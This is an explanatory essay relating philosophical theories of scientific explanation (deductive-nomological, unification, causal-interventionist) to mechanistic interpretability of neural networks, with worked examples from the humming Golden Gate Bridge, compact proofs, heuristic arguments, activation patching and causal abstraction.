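# What counts as a satisfactory explanation, and whether a system's behaviour can be explained from its basic components

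## The question and the terms it needs

An explanation of a system's behaviour answers a why-question, such as why the planets move in ellipses, why a bridge has begun to hum, or why a chess program gave up its queen. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what such an answer must contain. One view is that a complete account of a system's smallest parts would always provide it. This is hard to test because nobody has such an account for most systems, but we do have one for trained neural networks, the programs at the core of today's AI systems.

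The people who build a neural network can read every number stored in it and compute its output for any input. They can also change any of those numbers halfway through a run and repeat the run exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to the position of a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. They write that understanding these networks nevertheless "remains elusive". If a network answers one question correctly and a nearly identical one wrongly, its builders often cannot say why. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks, have found some partial answers. More data about the parts would not help, because the builders already have all of it.

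### Explaining, and four things near it

The *explanandum* is the fact or pattern to be explained, and the *explanans* is the set of statements offered to explain it. The terms became common through a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, which shaped most of the later debate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, uses the example of a car radiator that ruptures overnight. The explanandum is that the radiator ruptured, and the explanans is that the car stood outside without antifreeze while the temperature fell to 10°F, perhaps together with the law that water expands when it freezes.

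An explanandum is always a statement, not just a thing. Carl Hempel illustrates this with the northern lights in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). A request to explain the aurora has no clear meaning until someone specifies a fact about it, such as that it normally appears only at fairly high northern latitudes, or that it is brightest and most frequent when sunspots peak. "Explain this neural network" is similarly unclear, but someone could answer "Why does it add two-digit numbers correctly and get three-digit ones wrong?"

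Of the activities related to explanation, description is the easiest to distinguish from it. A bird guidebook may describe a species' plumage accurately without explaining why the species has that plumage.

Predicting is harder to separate from explaining. A rapidly falling barometer allows a confident forecast of a storm but does not explain it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, the approaching storm instead explains the falling barometer.

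People also ask "why" when they want a justification rather than an explanation. If a forecaster says that Hurricane Delia will veer out into the Atlantic and someone asks why that should be so, they want evidence for the forecast. Hempel calls this a reason-seeking question and distinguishes it from an explanation-seeking question, which takes the fact for granted and asks what accounts for it. Similarly, a chatbot's list of good reasons for its answer may justify the answer without being evidence of the computation that produced it.

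Finally, understanding happens in a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the view that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it, so a correct explanation in an unread book produces no understanding. Philosophers disagree about whether perfect prediction would be enough for understanding. In his later work, Salmon imagined a demon that predicts everything because it knows every law and every initial condition in the universe. He held that it would still lack scientific understanding, because it would have no concept of what causes what. For Hempel, showing that a phenomenon was to be expected, given the laws and the circumstances, is exactly what lets people understand it. The engineer with a full copy of a network is in a similar position to the demon, on a small scale.

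Some questions do not ask for an explanation. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, whose work Salmon reviews, contrasted the height of Mount Kilimanjaro with the humming of a tea kettle just before the water boils. Someone can *tell* a friend the height of the mountain, but it would be odd to say that they had *explained* it. The kettle's humming does call for an explanation. "What will the network output for this input?" is like the question of the mountain's height. The network's builders can compute the answer, but doing so does not settle any of the questions about the network that call for an explanation.

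### Systems, components, and what a network consists of

A *system* is a collection of interacting parts that someone treats as one thing, with a boundary around it. Its *basic components* are the smallest parts in a given description. For the same machine, these may be transistors to a chip designer, instructions to a programmer, and the numbers inside a neural network to a researcher who studies such networks. A system's *behaviour* is what it does across a range of conditions. A single output is one instance of behaviour, but people usually want the pattern explained.

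A neural network is, concretely, a very long calculation. In a language model, software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The smallest working unit is a *neuron*. It multiplies each number that it receives by a stored number, a *weight*, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed rule to the total. One common rule replaces any negative total with zero. For a neuron with two inputs this gives

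a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ the weights, and b one more stored number, the bias, which people usually count among the weights. With inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and a bias of 0.1, the total is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1, so the neuron's output is 0.5. Change the second weight to −0.5 and the total drops to −0.4, so the output is 0.

That output, the a in the formula, is the neuron's *activation*. Activations vary with the input, while the weights are fixed after training. A *layer* is a group of neurons that receive the same numbers and pass their outputs to the next layer.

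Most language models are transformers, which also contain *attention heads*. A head moves information between positions in the text. At each token, it computes a score for that token and every earlier one, then adds in a mixture of information from those positions, weighted by the scores. In "the bridge hummed because it was windy", a head at "hummed" could bring in information from "bridge". The scores come from multiplying activations by more weights. A large model has billions of weights, but no single step is much harder than the sum above.

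Training, not a programmer, sets the values of the weights, usually starting from random ones. A program feeds in text, compares the network's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error. It makes all those changes at once and repeats the process an enormous number of times, a procedure called gradient descent. Later stages of training may score the outputs differently, for instance by whether a person preferred them, but they adjust the weights in much the same way. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it, "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown". Trained weights therefore lack the variable names and comments that programmers write in ordinary programs.

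It also matters what counts as part of the system. Strictly, a language *model* gives only a probability for each possible next token. Other software picks a token, feeds it back in, and may also run a web search. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the whole a language model system, and in their view only the system has behaviour. An explanation of a chatbot's behaviour that covers only the weights may therefore leave out some of what produced it.

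### Four true answers about a humming bridge

On 5 June 2020, in a strong westerly wind, the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco began to hum, and people could hear it far away. *Approve Actions Relative to Reducing Wind Induced Sound*, by the bridge's engineers Eberle, Bauer-Furbush and Mulligan (2021), contains the material for four different answers to the question of why it hums, all of them true.

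The bridge hums because wind passing the railing slats breaks up into small whirls, or vortices, which peel off at a regular rate. For a round wire, the rate is roughly 0.2 times the wind speed divided by the thickness of the wire, so a wire 5 millimetres thick in a wind of 10 metres per second sheds about 400 vortices a second. A flat slat needs a different constant in the same formula. As the wind picks up, the rate rises until it matches a frequency at which the slats naturally vibrate, and they produce a low tone. Anyone who accepts the laws and knows the conditions can deduce that the bridge will hum. This is a *derivational* explanation, which shows that the explanandum follows from laws or axioms together with stated conditions.

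It hums because wind is flowing past the bare edges of the slats, and with different edges it would mostly be quiet. The engineers' consultants put a full-size piece of railing in a wind tunnel and tried 110 combinations of wind speed and direction. The bare railing produced a tone louder than 80 decibels in 54 of them. With thin aluminium clips and rubber inserts over the slat edges, it did so in 4. The tests also ruled out the railing posts, the top rail and the wind fairing as sources. This kind of answer is *causal*, meaning that it identifies what produced the explanandum and what would have happened if that had been different.

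The railing hums because of how it is put together. When the slats vibrate in certain patterns, they push on the air like the cone of a loudspeaker and produce the low tone of between 280 and 700 hertz. A separate high tone, at about 1,100 hertz, comes from standing waves in the air between the slats rather than from vibrating metal. The spacing and depth of the slats set its pitch. This is a *structural* explanation, which shows how a system's parts and their organisation produce its behaviour.

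The bridge also hums because its owner changed the railing. According to the Golden Gate Bridge District's *Golden Gate Bridge Announces Proposed Solution for Wind Induced Sounds* (2021), the district replaced the wide slats with thin ones that let more wind through, as part of a retrofit to keep the bridge stable in storms. The retrofit was needed all the more because the district was also adding suicide-prevention netting, which catches the wind. An answer that explains how a system came to be as it is counts as *genetic*, in the sense of "genesis" rather than genes.

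These answers are compatible, but they are useful for different things. The day after the hum began, the Golden Gate Bridge District's *Golden Gate Bridge Now Sings During High Winds Due to Retrofit* (2020) correctly traced it to the new railing and called it "known and inevitable". This history of the hum did not show how to quieten the railing. Eighteen months later, after the wind-tunnel work, the district's engineers were proposing the clips.

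Two bridges can also share one of these answers and differ in another. *Highway Bureau targets late April fix for Danjiang Bridge noise* (Yu and Lee, 2026) describes a new bridge in Taiwan that hummed before it opened. Preliminary inspections pointed to wind passing through the pedestrian handrails, so the cause looks much like San Francisco's, but the history is different because the Danjiang Bridge had not been retrofitted. Taiwanese officials looked at the Golden Gate case and planned U-shaped rubber strips to damp the vibration. For that they needed the causal and structural answers, but not the reasons for San Francisco's retrofit.

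### Other lists

There is no standard list of kinds of explanation. The best-known list is probably that of the American philosopher Ernest Nagel, who in *The Structure of Science* (1961) distinguished four kinds: deductive, probabilistic, functional (or teleological) and genetic, as the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1994) records. Nagel's deductive kind is close to the derivational answer about the bridge, and his genetic kind matches the answer from history. A probabilistic explanation makes the explanandum likely but not certain. For example, we can explain Jones's recovery from a streptococcus infection by saying that Jones took penicillin and that most infected people who take it recover. A functional explanation appeals to a purpose, as when we say that the new slats are thin in order to let the wind through. The hum has no functional explanation because it serves no purpose.

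Nagel's list has no separate heading for causal explanation, perhaps partly because many philosophers of the period distrusted the notion of cause and wanted to analyse it in terms of laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel treated causal explanations simply as deductive ones that cite causal laws. Nagel's headings also overlap. The draft thesis chapter *Analysis* quotes his view that genetic explanations are "by and large probabilistic", which would place many cases under both the genetic and probabilistic headings.

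More recent authors classify explanations differently again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the computations inside a network that produce its outputs, as a search for causal-mechanistic explanations. They contrast these with statistical, purposive and law-based explanations, and do not list historical ones.

Derivational, causal and structural answers should be kept apart for neural networks because some are much harder to get than others. The builders can derive each output with little extra effort by running the network. They can also test causes by changing any part and running it again, but with billions of parts they first need some idea of what to change. Finding a structural answer, which means working out which parts do what, takes a great deal of work. A list that combined the three would obscure why networks are puzzling, which is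 that their builders can derive an output without knowing what the parts do.

### Three questions about components

People sometimes say that a system is "nothing but" its parts. The phrase can mean at least three things, and a person can accept one and deny the others.

One is that the components *fix* the behaviour, meaning that two systems with the same parts, in the same arrangement and the same conditions, could not behave differently. Philosophers then say that the behaviour *supervenes* on the parts. This is true of a neural network considered as a mathematical function, because the same weights and the same input give the same output. The claim is almost as settled in biology, at least among the philosophers who argue about reduction. Rosenberg (2001) notes in *Reductionism in a Historical Science* that antireductionists accept that the physical and chemical facts fix all the biological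 ones, but reject the reductionists' claim about explanation.

Another is that someone could *derive* the behaviour from the components. For a single output of a network this is again easy, if tedious, because running the network is the derivation. It is harder for a pattern across many inputs, such as a network never revealing a certain password, whatever anyone types. There are far too many possible inputs to run them all, so a derivation would have to cover them in some general way, and there may be no short one. For some systems and some questions, a general method of finding the answer is logically impossible.

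The remaining question is whether the derivation explains anything. A printout could correctly list every multiplication and addition that led from a network's weights and input to the answer "Paris" when someone asked for the capital of France. A reader could check all the billions of steps and still not know whether the network had drawn on something like a stored fact about France or had just picked the city that most often appears near the word "capital". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that the printout describes the computation in the wrong terms. The variables that matter in a network's computation, which they call features, are generally not individual neurons or weights, and researchers have to posit them and then look for them, as physicists did with subatomic particles. If they are right, an engineer can know everything about the basic components and still not know which facts about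 them to include in an explanation.

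## Derivational explanation: deducing the behaviour from laws and conditions

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) opens with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, and the glass expands and leaves more room for the mercury, so the level drops. When the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands much more than the glass did, and the level rises.

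Some of the statements in this account describe particular conditions, such as that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is now in hot water. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the mercury will fall and then rise. Hempel and Oppenheim held that scientific explanation generally has this form, which philosophers now call the *deductive-nomological model*, from the Greek *nomos*, "law":

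C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (statements of particular conditions)
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
therefore E (the explanandum)

Numbers make the deduction easier to check. Suppose the bulb holds 200 cubic millimetres of mercury, the tube's bore has a cross-section of 0.02 square millimetres, and the water warms the glass and mercury by 50°C. Ordinary glass expands by about 0.000025 of its volume per degree, and mercury by about 0.00018. If all the glass warmed before any of the mercury, the bulb's capacity would grow by 200 × 0.000025 × 50 = 0.25 cubic millimetres, and the column would fall by 0.25 ÷ 0.02 = 12.5 millimetres. The mercury would then expand by 200 × 0.00018 × 50 = 1.8 cubic millimetres and push the column up by 90 millimetres, to 77.5 millimetres above where it started. The dip in a real thermometer is smaller because the mercury starts to warm before the glass has finished.

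Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation:

- **R1.** The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. Here the arithmetic takes care of that.
- **R2.** The explanans must contain general laws, and the derivation must need them. Without the expansion rates, nothing follows about the column. Particular conditions are optional, because people also explain laws by deriving them from wider laws, as Newton's laws (with the earth's mass and radius) yield Galileo's law of falling bodies. Ernest Nagel's theory of reduction applies the same idea to whole theories.
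- **R3.** Experiment or observation must be able to test the explanans, at least in principle. This already follows from R1, since an explanans that entails an observable fact is testable through that fact.
- **R4.** The explanans must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered asking only for strong evidence, but then an explanation could be correct one year and stop being correct the next, when new evidence came in. They thought it more natural to say that such an explanation had never been correct.

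On this model, explanation and prediction have the same form. Deriving E from laws and conditions explains E if we already know that E occurred, and predicts E if the derivation comes before the event. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone could have used it to predict the event beforehand. Many everyday explanations fail this test. For example, they considered "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" incomplete because it would not have let anyone predict the accident.

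The philosopher Michael Scriven thought this too strict. He argued that if my knee hits the desk and tips over the inkwell, the knock explains the spill without anyone citing a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel replied that saying the knock caused the spill tacitly implies a regularity connecting knocks with spills. Rolf Eberle, David Kaplan and Richard Montague criticised the formal version of the analysis, and Kaplan proposed a replacement in *Explanation Revisited* (1961), but the most damaging objections don't require formal logic.

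### A shadow and a birth-control pill

A flagpole 10 metres high stands in sunlight, with the sun 40° above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow is 10 ÷ tan 40°, or about 11.9 metres long. This is a good explanation of the shadow's length. But we can also use the same law and angle to deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length. This second deduction meets all four conditions: it is valid, it needs the law, anyone can test it, and its premises are true. Yet the pole is not 10 metres high because of its shadow. The model leaves out the direction of explanation. The usual diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round, which one can check by asking what would happen if somebody changed either of them.

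In Wesley Salmon's example, all males who regularly take birth-control pills fail to get pregnant, John Jones is a male who regularly takes them, and therefore John Jones fails to get pregnant. The argument again meets R1, R3 and R4. A defender of the model could argue that it fails R2 because the generalisation about males is not a law. Hempel did distinguish laws, such as that gases expand when heated at constant pressure, from accidental truths, such as that every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald. But he never found a satisfactory criterion for telling them apart, and the generalisation about males and pills has no exceptions and is not accidental.

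This deduction fails as an explanation because the pills are irrelevant. Jones would not have become pregnant without them either. Salmon commented that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". Adding a true premise never makes a valid deduction invalid, so a model that identifies explanations with valid deductions cannot exclude irrelevant premises.

### Kitcher's repair

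Philip Kitcher also treated explanations as deductions, but he held that a deduction explains only if it fits the set of *argument patterns* that best unifies everything we accept. A pattern is an argument with blanks, together with instructions for filling them and a note of which lines are premises and which follow from others. For example, a pattern might include the line "Organisms with two copies of allele A develop trait P", where a biologist can replace A with the sickling allele and P with sickle-cell anaemia. The best set yields the most conclusions from the fewest and strictest patterns. Strictness matters because a loose enough pattern, such as "P happened because P had to happen", would cover every fact.

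We normally explain the size of an object by how it originated and what has happened to it since. Kitcher points out that this one pattern covers flagpoles, mountains and stars. Adding a second pattern, which derives sizes from shadows, would lengthen the list of patterns without adding a conclusion. If the shadow pattern replaced the original one, we would lose many conclusions, because plenty of objects cast no shadow. So the shadow derivation does not belong to the best set of derivations. The explanation that cites the pills fails for a similar reason, because a pattern that cites being male covers both the men who take them and the men who do not.

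The reply about the flagpole is less convincing than the one about the pills. It relies on the fact that many things lack shadows, which seems irrelevant, since a shadow would not explain a pole's height even if everything had one. Eric Barnes raised a related difficulty in 1992. Using Newton's laws, an astronomer can calculate the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones. Both calculations use the same laws and the same sorts of premises, and they yield equally many conclusions, so they unify equally well. Yet most people think only the forward calculation is an explanation. Someone could answer that fundamental physics has no preferred direction of explanation, but Kitcher could not easily say so, because he wanted to recover our ordinary causal judgements from unification. He also gave no general rule for weighing the number of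 patterns against their strictness.

### The derivation that every network supplies

Running a neural network derives its output, and the derivation meets Hempel and Oppenheim's four requirements about as well as the thermometer calculation does. The weights and the input are the particular conditions, and the rules for computing each activation serve as the laws. The premises are testable and true. The derivation also goes in the right direction, from input to output.

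The derivation's fault is closer to that of the birth-control pills example. For a large network, it lists billions of premises in the same way, even though most could change a little without changing the answer. It also covers only one input, so the engineer has to begin again if the user changes a word in the question.

Kitcher's criterion does not identify the fault, because it counts only patterns. "Multiply, add, apply the rule, pass the result on" is a single strict pattern that covers every output the network can produce, so it meets the criterion very well. Everything that distinguishes this network from any other is in the numbers that fill the pattern's blanks. To identify the fault, we also have to compare a derivation's length with how much it covers.

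A derivation that goes through every input one by one is general but not short. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) raises this objection to an earlier analysis of networks that do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had worked out what part of such a network does by trying every input. Their description was as large as the function itself, so it compressed nothing, and the method would be hopeless for larger inputs.

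A derivation that is both short and general has to skip most of the details. It can stay valid only if those details make no difference to the conclusion, or a difference small enough to bound. Shortness therefore forces the writer to separate the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones, which the four conditions could not do.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to check completely. They trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network had one attention layer with a single head, and no layers of neurons. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy across all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

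The researchers first worked out how the networks do the task. The head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so if a sequence contains 38 and 41, the 41 gets about 40 times the weight of the 38. It then copies what it has attended to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

They then used this account to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. Each of their 102 proof strategies consists of a program that computes a percentage from the network's weights and a general argument that this percentage never exceeds the true accuracy. Wherever a strategy ignores a detail, it must assume the worst case for that detail. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations. Guaranteeing 0% accuracy takes no computation, while running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but makes the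 proof extremely long.

The *cubic* strategy comes between these extremes. It checks only sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. Because the head's output is a weighted average, the researchers could show that a network that handles these simpler sequences correctly also handles mixtures of them. The *sub-cubic* strategies go further and never consider three numbers at once. They rely on the finding that numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so one worst case can stand in for all of them.

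| Proof strategy | Operations (approx.) | Accuracy it guarantees | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Quadratic, most simplified | 2²¹ (2 million) | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The last column gives how many quantities someone would still have to look up after accepting the structure that the proof assumes. By using a little understanding of the network, the cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the guarantee drops by less than five percentage points. The next sixteenfold reduction in operations lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. After that the trade-off gets worse, and some strategies that simplify the network further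 weaken the guarantee without reducing the work at this size.

The guarantees also served as a check on whether the account was true of a given network. Several strategies assume that the head's scores depend only on how large each number is. Where this assumption was more accurate, proofs of the same length tended to give higher guarantees, though the correlation was moderate (R² of 0.41 in the clearest case).

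Proofs of this kind have trouble with small remainders. The scores come from multiplying four matrices, each a simple matrix plus a small remainder that looks like noise. The remainders mostly cancel in the real network, but a proof that doesn't explain why they cancel has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee useless here. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such remainders don't build up. They also found no short way to handle the copying step, and they report that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

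Later researchers used compact proofs to compare rival accounts of the same network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examined networks that learn the multiplication table of a group, a mathematical structure such as the symmetries of a shape. An earlier account held that each neuron responds identically to all the elements within certain blocks, which would let a proof check only one element per block. That account had shortcomings that made it hard to turn into a compact proof, whereas the paper's own account gave useful guarantees for most of the trained networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading mechanistic explanations in general, using the tightness of the guarantee to measure accuracy and the length of the proof to measure simplicity.

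People wrote all these proofs by hand, for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to construct a proof from a *crosscoder*, a tool that researchers train to rewrite a network's activations across many layers as combinations of features from a single list. The paper mainly uses a 33-million-weight language model that writes children's stories. The resulting guarantee was informative for a single layer of neurons but vacuous for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features act on the same neuron. Penalising such overlaps during training raised the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy. This removes some of the error, but the method remains impractical for large models.

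### Giving up certainty

Because worst-case assumptions make the errors pile up, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing them with assumptions about the typical case. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded their project, has been trying to do this with *heuristic arguments*. Like a proof, a heuristic argument works forward from the structure of a system. Where information is missing, the default assumption is that quantities are independent, rather than that they combine in the worst way. The result is an estimate, which a better argument can overturn.

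Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. If each holds one time in a million and nothing in the structure connects them, the estimated chance of an alarm is one in 10¹⁸. An engineer who ran the system on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. If the conditions are connected in a way the argument leaves out, the estimate could be badly wrong, and a better argument would have to include the connection.

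The centre calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it never assumes that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose structural analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs tested. A statistician would guess that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its figure for those hundred inputs only, until an explanation gave it reason to expect the same elsewhere. The statistician may predict better here, but has learned only that there is probably some reason for the pattern.

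In 2025 the centre adopted a target called the *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that every network design has a mechanistic estimator, and every setting of its weights has an explanation not much longer than the weights. Together, the two would estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling does in the same computing time. An early version had a loophole, since the "explanation" could just state the answer. The centre closed it by requiring one explanation to work for a random selection of related questions, which made generality a condition again. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the principle might supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, though the centre has not yet formally defined "mechanistic".

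The centre does not expect people to understand these explanations. They may be as long and as hard to read as the network, because they are meant for an algorithm to use. A heuristic argument of this kind could show that a network's behaviour was to be expected, which was Hempel's test of understanding, without helping the network's builders understand that behaviour.

The clearest result so far came in May 2026, when Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple layered networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method starts from the statistical distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the averages of the activations, how the activations vary together, and some more complicated correlations. They proved that, for sufficiently wide networks and small enough errors, it is more efficient than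 sampling by a factor equal to the number of neurons in a layer. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, it was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient, and its advantage was greater for rarer events. But these networks were untrained, so they had no learned behaviour to explain.

The programme is weakest on trained networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes a plan to watch training and record structure as it forms, partly because finished weights could in principle contain structure that no efficient analysis can find. The author admits that the centre does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding such structure and turning it into an explanation, and writes that continued failure there would be "a huge red flag".

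## Causal explanation: what would have happened otherwise

The flagpole example suggests that explanations have to respect the direction of causation. Philosophers who put causes at the centre of explanation then had to say what a cause is. The best-known answers come from Wesley Salmon, David Lewis and James Woodward. Woodward's is closest to what researchers do when they experiment on neural networks.

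### Processes, histories and interventions

In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon holds that explaining an event means showing how it fits into a "causal nexus", the web of causes and effects in the world. In a 1984 book he described this web as consisting of causal processes and the interactions between them. A causal process can carry a mark. If a car scrapes a wall, the scratch is still on the door a mile later. The car's shadow is only a pseudo-process, because it bends as it crosses a fence post but then returns to its old shape. An interaction occurs where two processes meet and both change, as when two cars collide. This account easily handles the flagpole, because sunlight travels past the pole to the ground and nothing that travels back from the shadow fixes the pole's height.

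The account has more trouble with relevance. Suppose a billiard player chalks a cue, and the cue ball picks up some of the chalk and passes it to the eight ball along with its momentum. Both travel by genuine causal processes, but only the momentum explains why the eight ball moves. Christopher Hitchcock raised this difficulty in 1995. It is worse in a neural network, where nearly every activation feeds into later ones.

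Lewis proposed in 1986 that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. One event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other, and an event's causal history contains everything it depends on, directly or through a chain of such dependence. The history of a car crash may include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Telling someone about any of these explains the crash to some extent, and which to mention depends on what they want to know. Because Lewis counts any information about the causal history as explanatory, his account offers little help to an engineer who already has the complete causal history of a network's output and needs to know which part of it matters.

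Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that X helps to explain Y if setting X to another value would change Y. The setting must be an *intervention*, which takes full control of X, affects Y only through X, and is independent of Y's other causes. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt this view in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They describe explaining as finding what makes a difference to the outcome, answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and making some control possible, at least in principle.

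Sawing the 10-metre flagpole down to 5 metres shortens its shadow from 11.9 metres to about 6. Shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its far end leaves the pole 10 metres high. Sawing the pole does not count as an intervention on the shadow, because the saw changes the pole directly. John Jones's birth-control pills also fail the test, since he would not become pregnant if he stopped taking them. The test does separate the two calculations about the planets that Kitcher could not tell apart, because nudging Mars today would change its future positions but not its past ones.

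According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward suggests that a generalisation can explain even if it does not qualify as a law, as long as it holds across some range of interventions. It can therefore have exceptions. Under Mendel's law of segregation, for example, each of a parent's two versions of a gene has an equal chance of reaching an egg or sperm cell, but some genes have better odds.

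Critics object that Woodward's account is circular, because its definition of an intervention already mentions causes. Woodward accepts this and does not claim to reduce causation to anything else. The circularity matters little for a neural network, because its code already specifies which numbers each number depends on.

### Why this rather than that

Many why-questions contain an unspoken contrast. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean why Adam rather than Eve, why the apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. Bas van Fraassen made such contrasts central to his theory of explanation in 1980.

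Whether a cause explains an outcome can depend on what the outcome is contrasted with. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a disease of the brain, and most of them never do. If Jones has paresis and Smith, who never had syphilis, does not, Jones's syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith developed paresis, but not why Jones developed it rather than Brown, who also had syphilis. The philosopher Peter Lipton concluded that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires citing a difference between their causal histories.

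The same goes for a language model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) uses the unfinished text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A competent model continues with "Juana". Whatever makes the model predict a name is part of why it chose "Juana" rather than "the", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "Juana" rather than "Kristi", because it favours both names equally. To explain that choice, it helps to compare a second text in which Juana gives the mango away and the right answer is "Kristi". The model's two runs share most of their causes, and the explanation has to lie in what differs between them.

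### Activation patching

Researchers turn this comparison into an experiment called *activation patching*:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in the respect of interest. The *base* input here is the text in which Kristi gives the mango, and the *source* input is the one in which Juana does.
2. Run the model on the source input and save its activations.
3. Run it on the base input and note how strongly it favours "Juana" over "Kristi".
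4. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite the activations at one place, such as one layer at one word, with those saved from the source run. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.
5. Measure how far the preference has moved towards that of the source run.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for other places in the model.

A common way to express the result is as a fraction:

effect = (patched − base) ÷ (source − base)

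Suppose the model's score for "Juana" minus its score for "Kristi" is 3 in the base run and −3 in the source run. If patching one place brings this difference to 0, the effect is (0 − 3) ÷ (−3 − 3), or one half. An effect near 1 means that the patched activations are enough to switch the answer, and an effect near 0 means that patching them makes almost no difference.

This shows where a difference matters, but not what the activations there represent. Neuroscientists have a similar problem. They often silence a group of neurons to test whether a behaviour needs it, and stimulate the group to test whether its activity is enough to produce the behaviour. Gomez-Marin argues in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* that even a group that passes both tests does not explain the behaviour. In his example of a cat chasing a mouse, the tests could show that the chase depends on certain neurons,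 but they would not supply a theory of chasing. He wants neuroscientists to study behaviour as carefully as they study neurons.

### Testing an algorithm on a network that adds

*Causal abstraction* addresses part of this objection because it requires researchers to state in advance what each part of the network is supposed to do. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method with a network that adds three whole numbers, x, y and z, each between 0 and 9.

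They begin with a hypothesis in the form of a simple algorithm. A person might add the first two numbers, keep the third in mind, and then add it:

S = x + y
w = z
output = S + w

The next step is to choose an *alignment*, which assigns each of the algorithm's variables to a place in the network. Here we guess that the network represents S at one place, L₁, and w at another, L₂. In a real study, researchers would search many possible pairs.

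The last step is to make the same change to the algorithm and the network and compare the results. The algorithm outputs 6 on the base input (1, 2, 3), and its variable S is 9 on the source input (4, 5, 6). If we rerun it on the base input with S set to 9, it outputs 9 + 3, or 12. We then run the network on (1, 2, 3) and replace the activations at L₁ with those from its run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network also outputs 12. This is an *interchange intervention*, and Geiger and colleagues note that many people know it as activation patching. Here, though, we can use the algorithm to predict exactly what the swap should do.

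A single success proves little. Each number in this source input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base input, so the network would output 12 whichever two numbers L₁ combined. A source input of (4, 6, 9) is a better test:

| What L₁ might represent | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
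| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million ways to choose a base and a source. If the network and the algorithm agree on all of them, and on the corresponding swaps for w, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The activations at L₁ could still contain traces of z, but these would have no effect on the output through L₁. A method that only measured correlations could not distinguish these traces from information the network uses.

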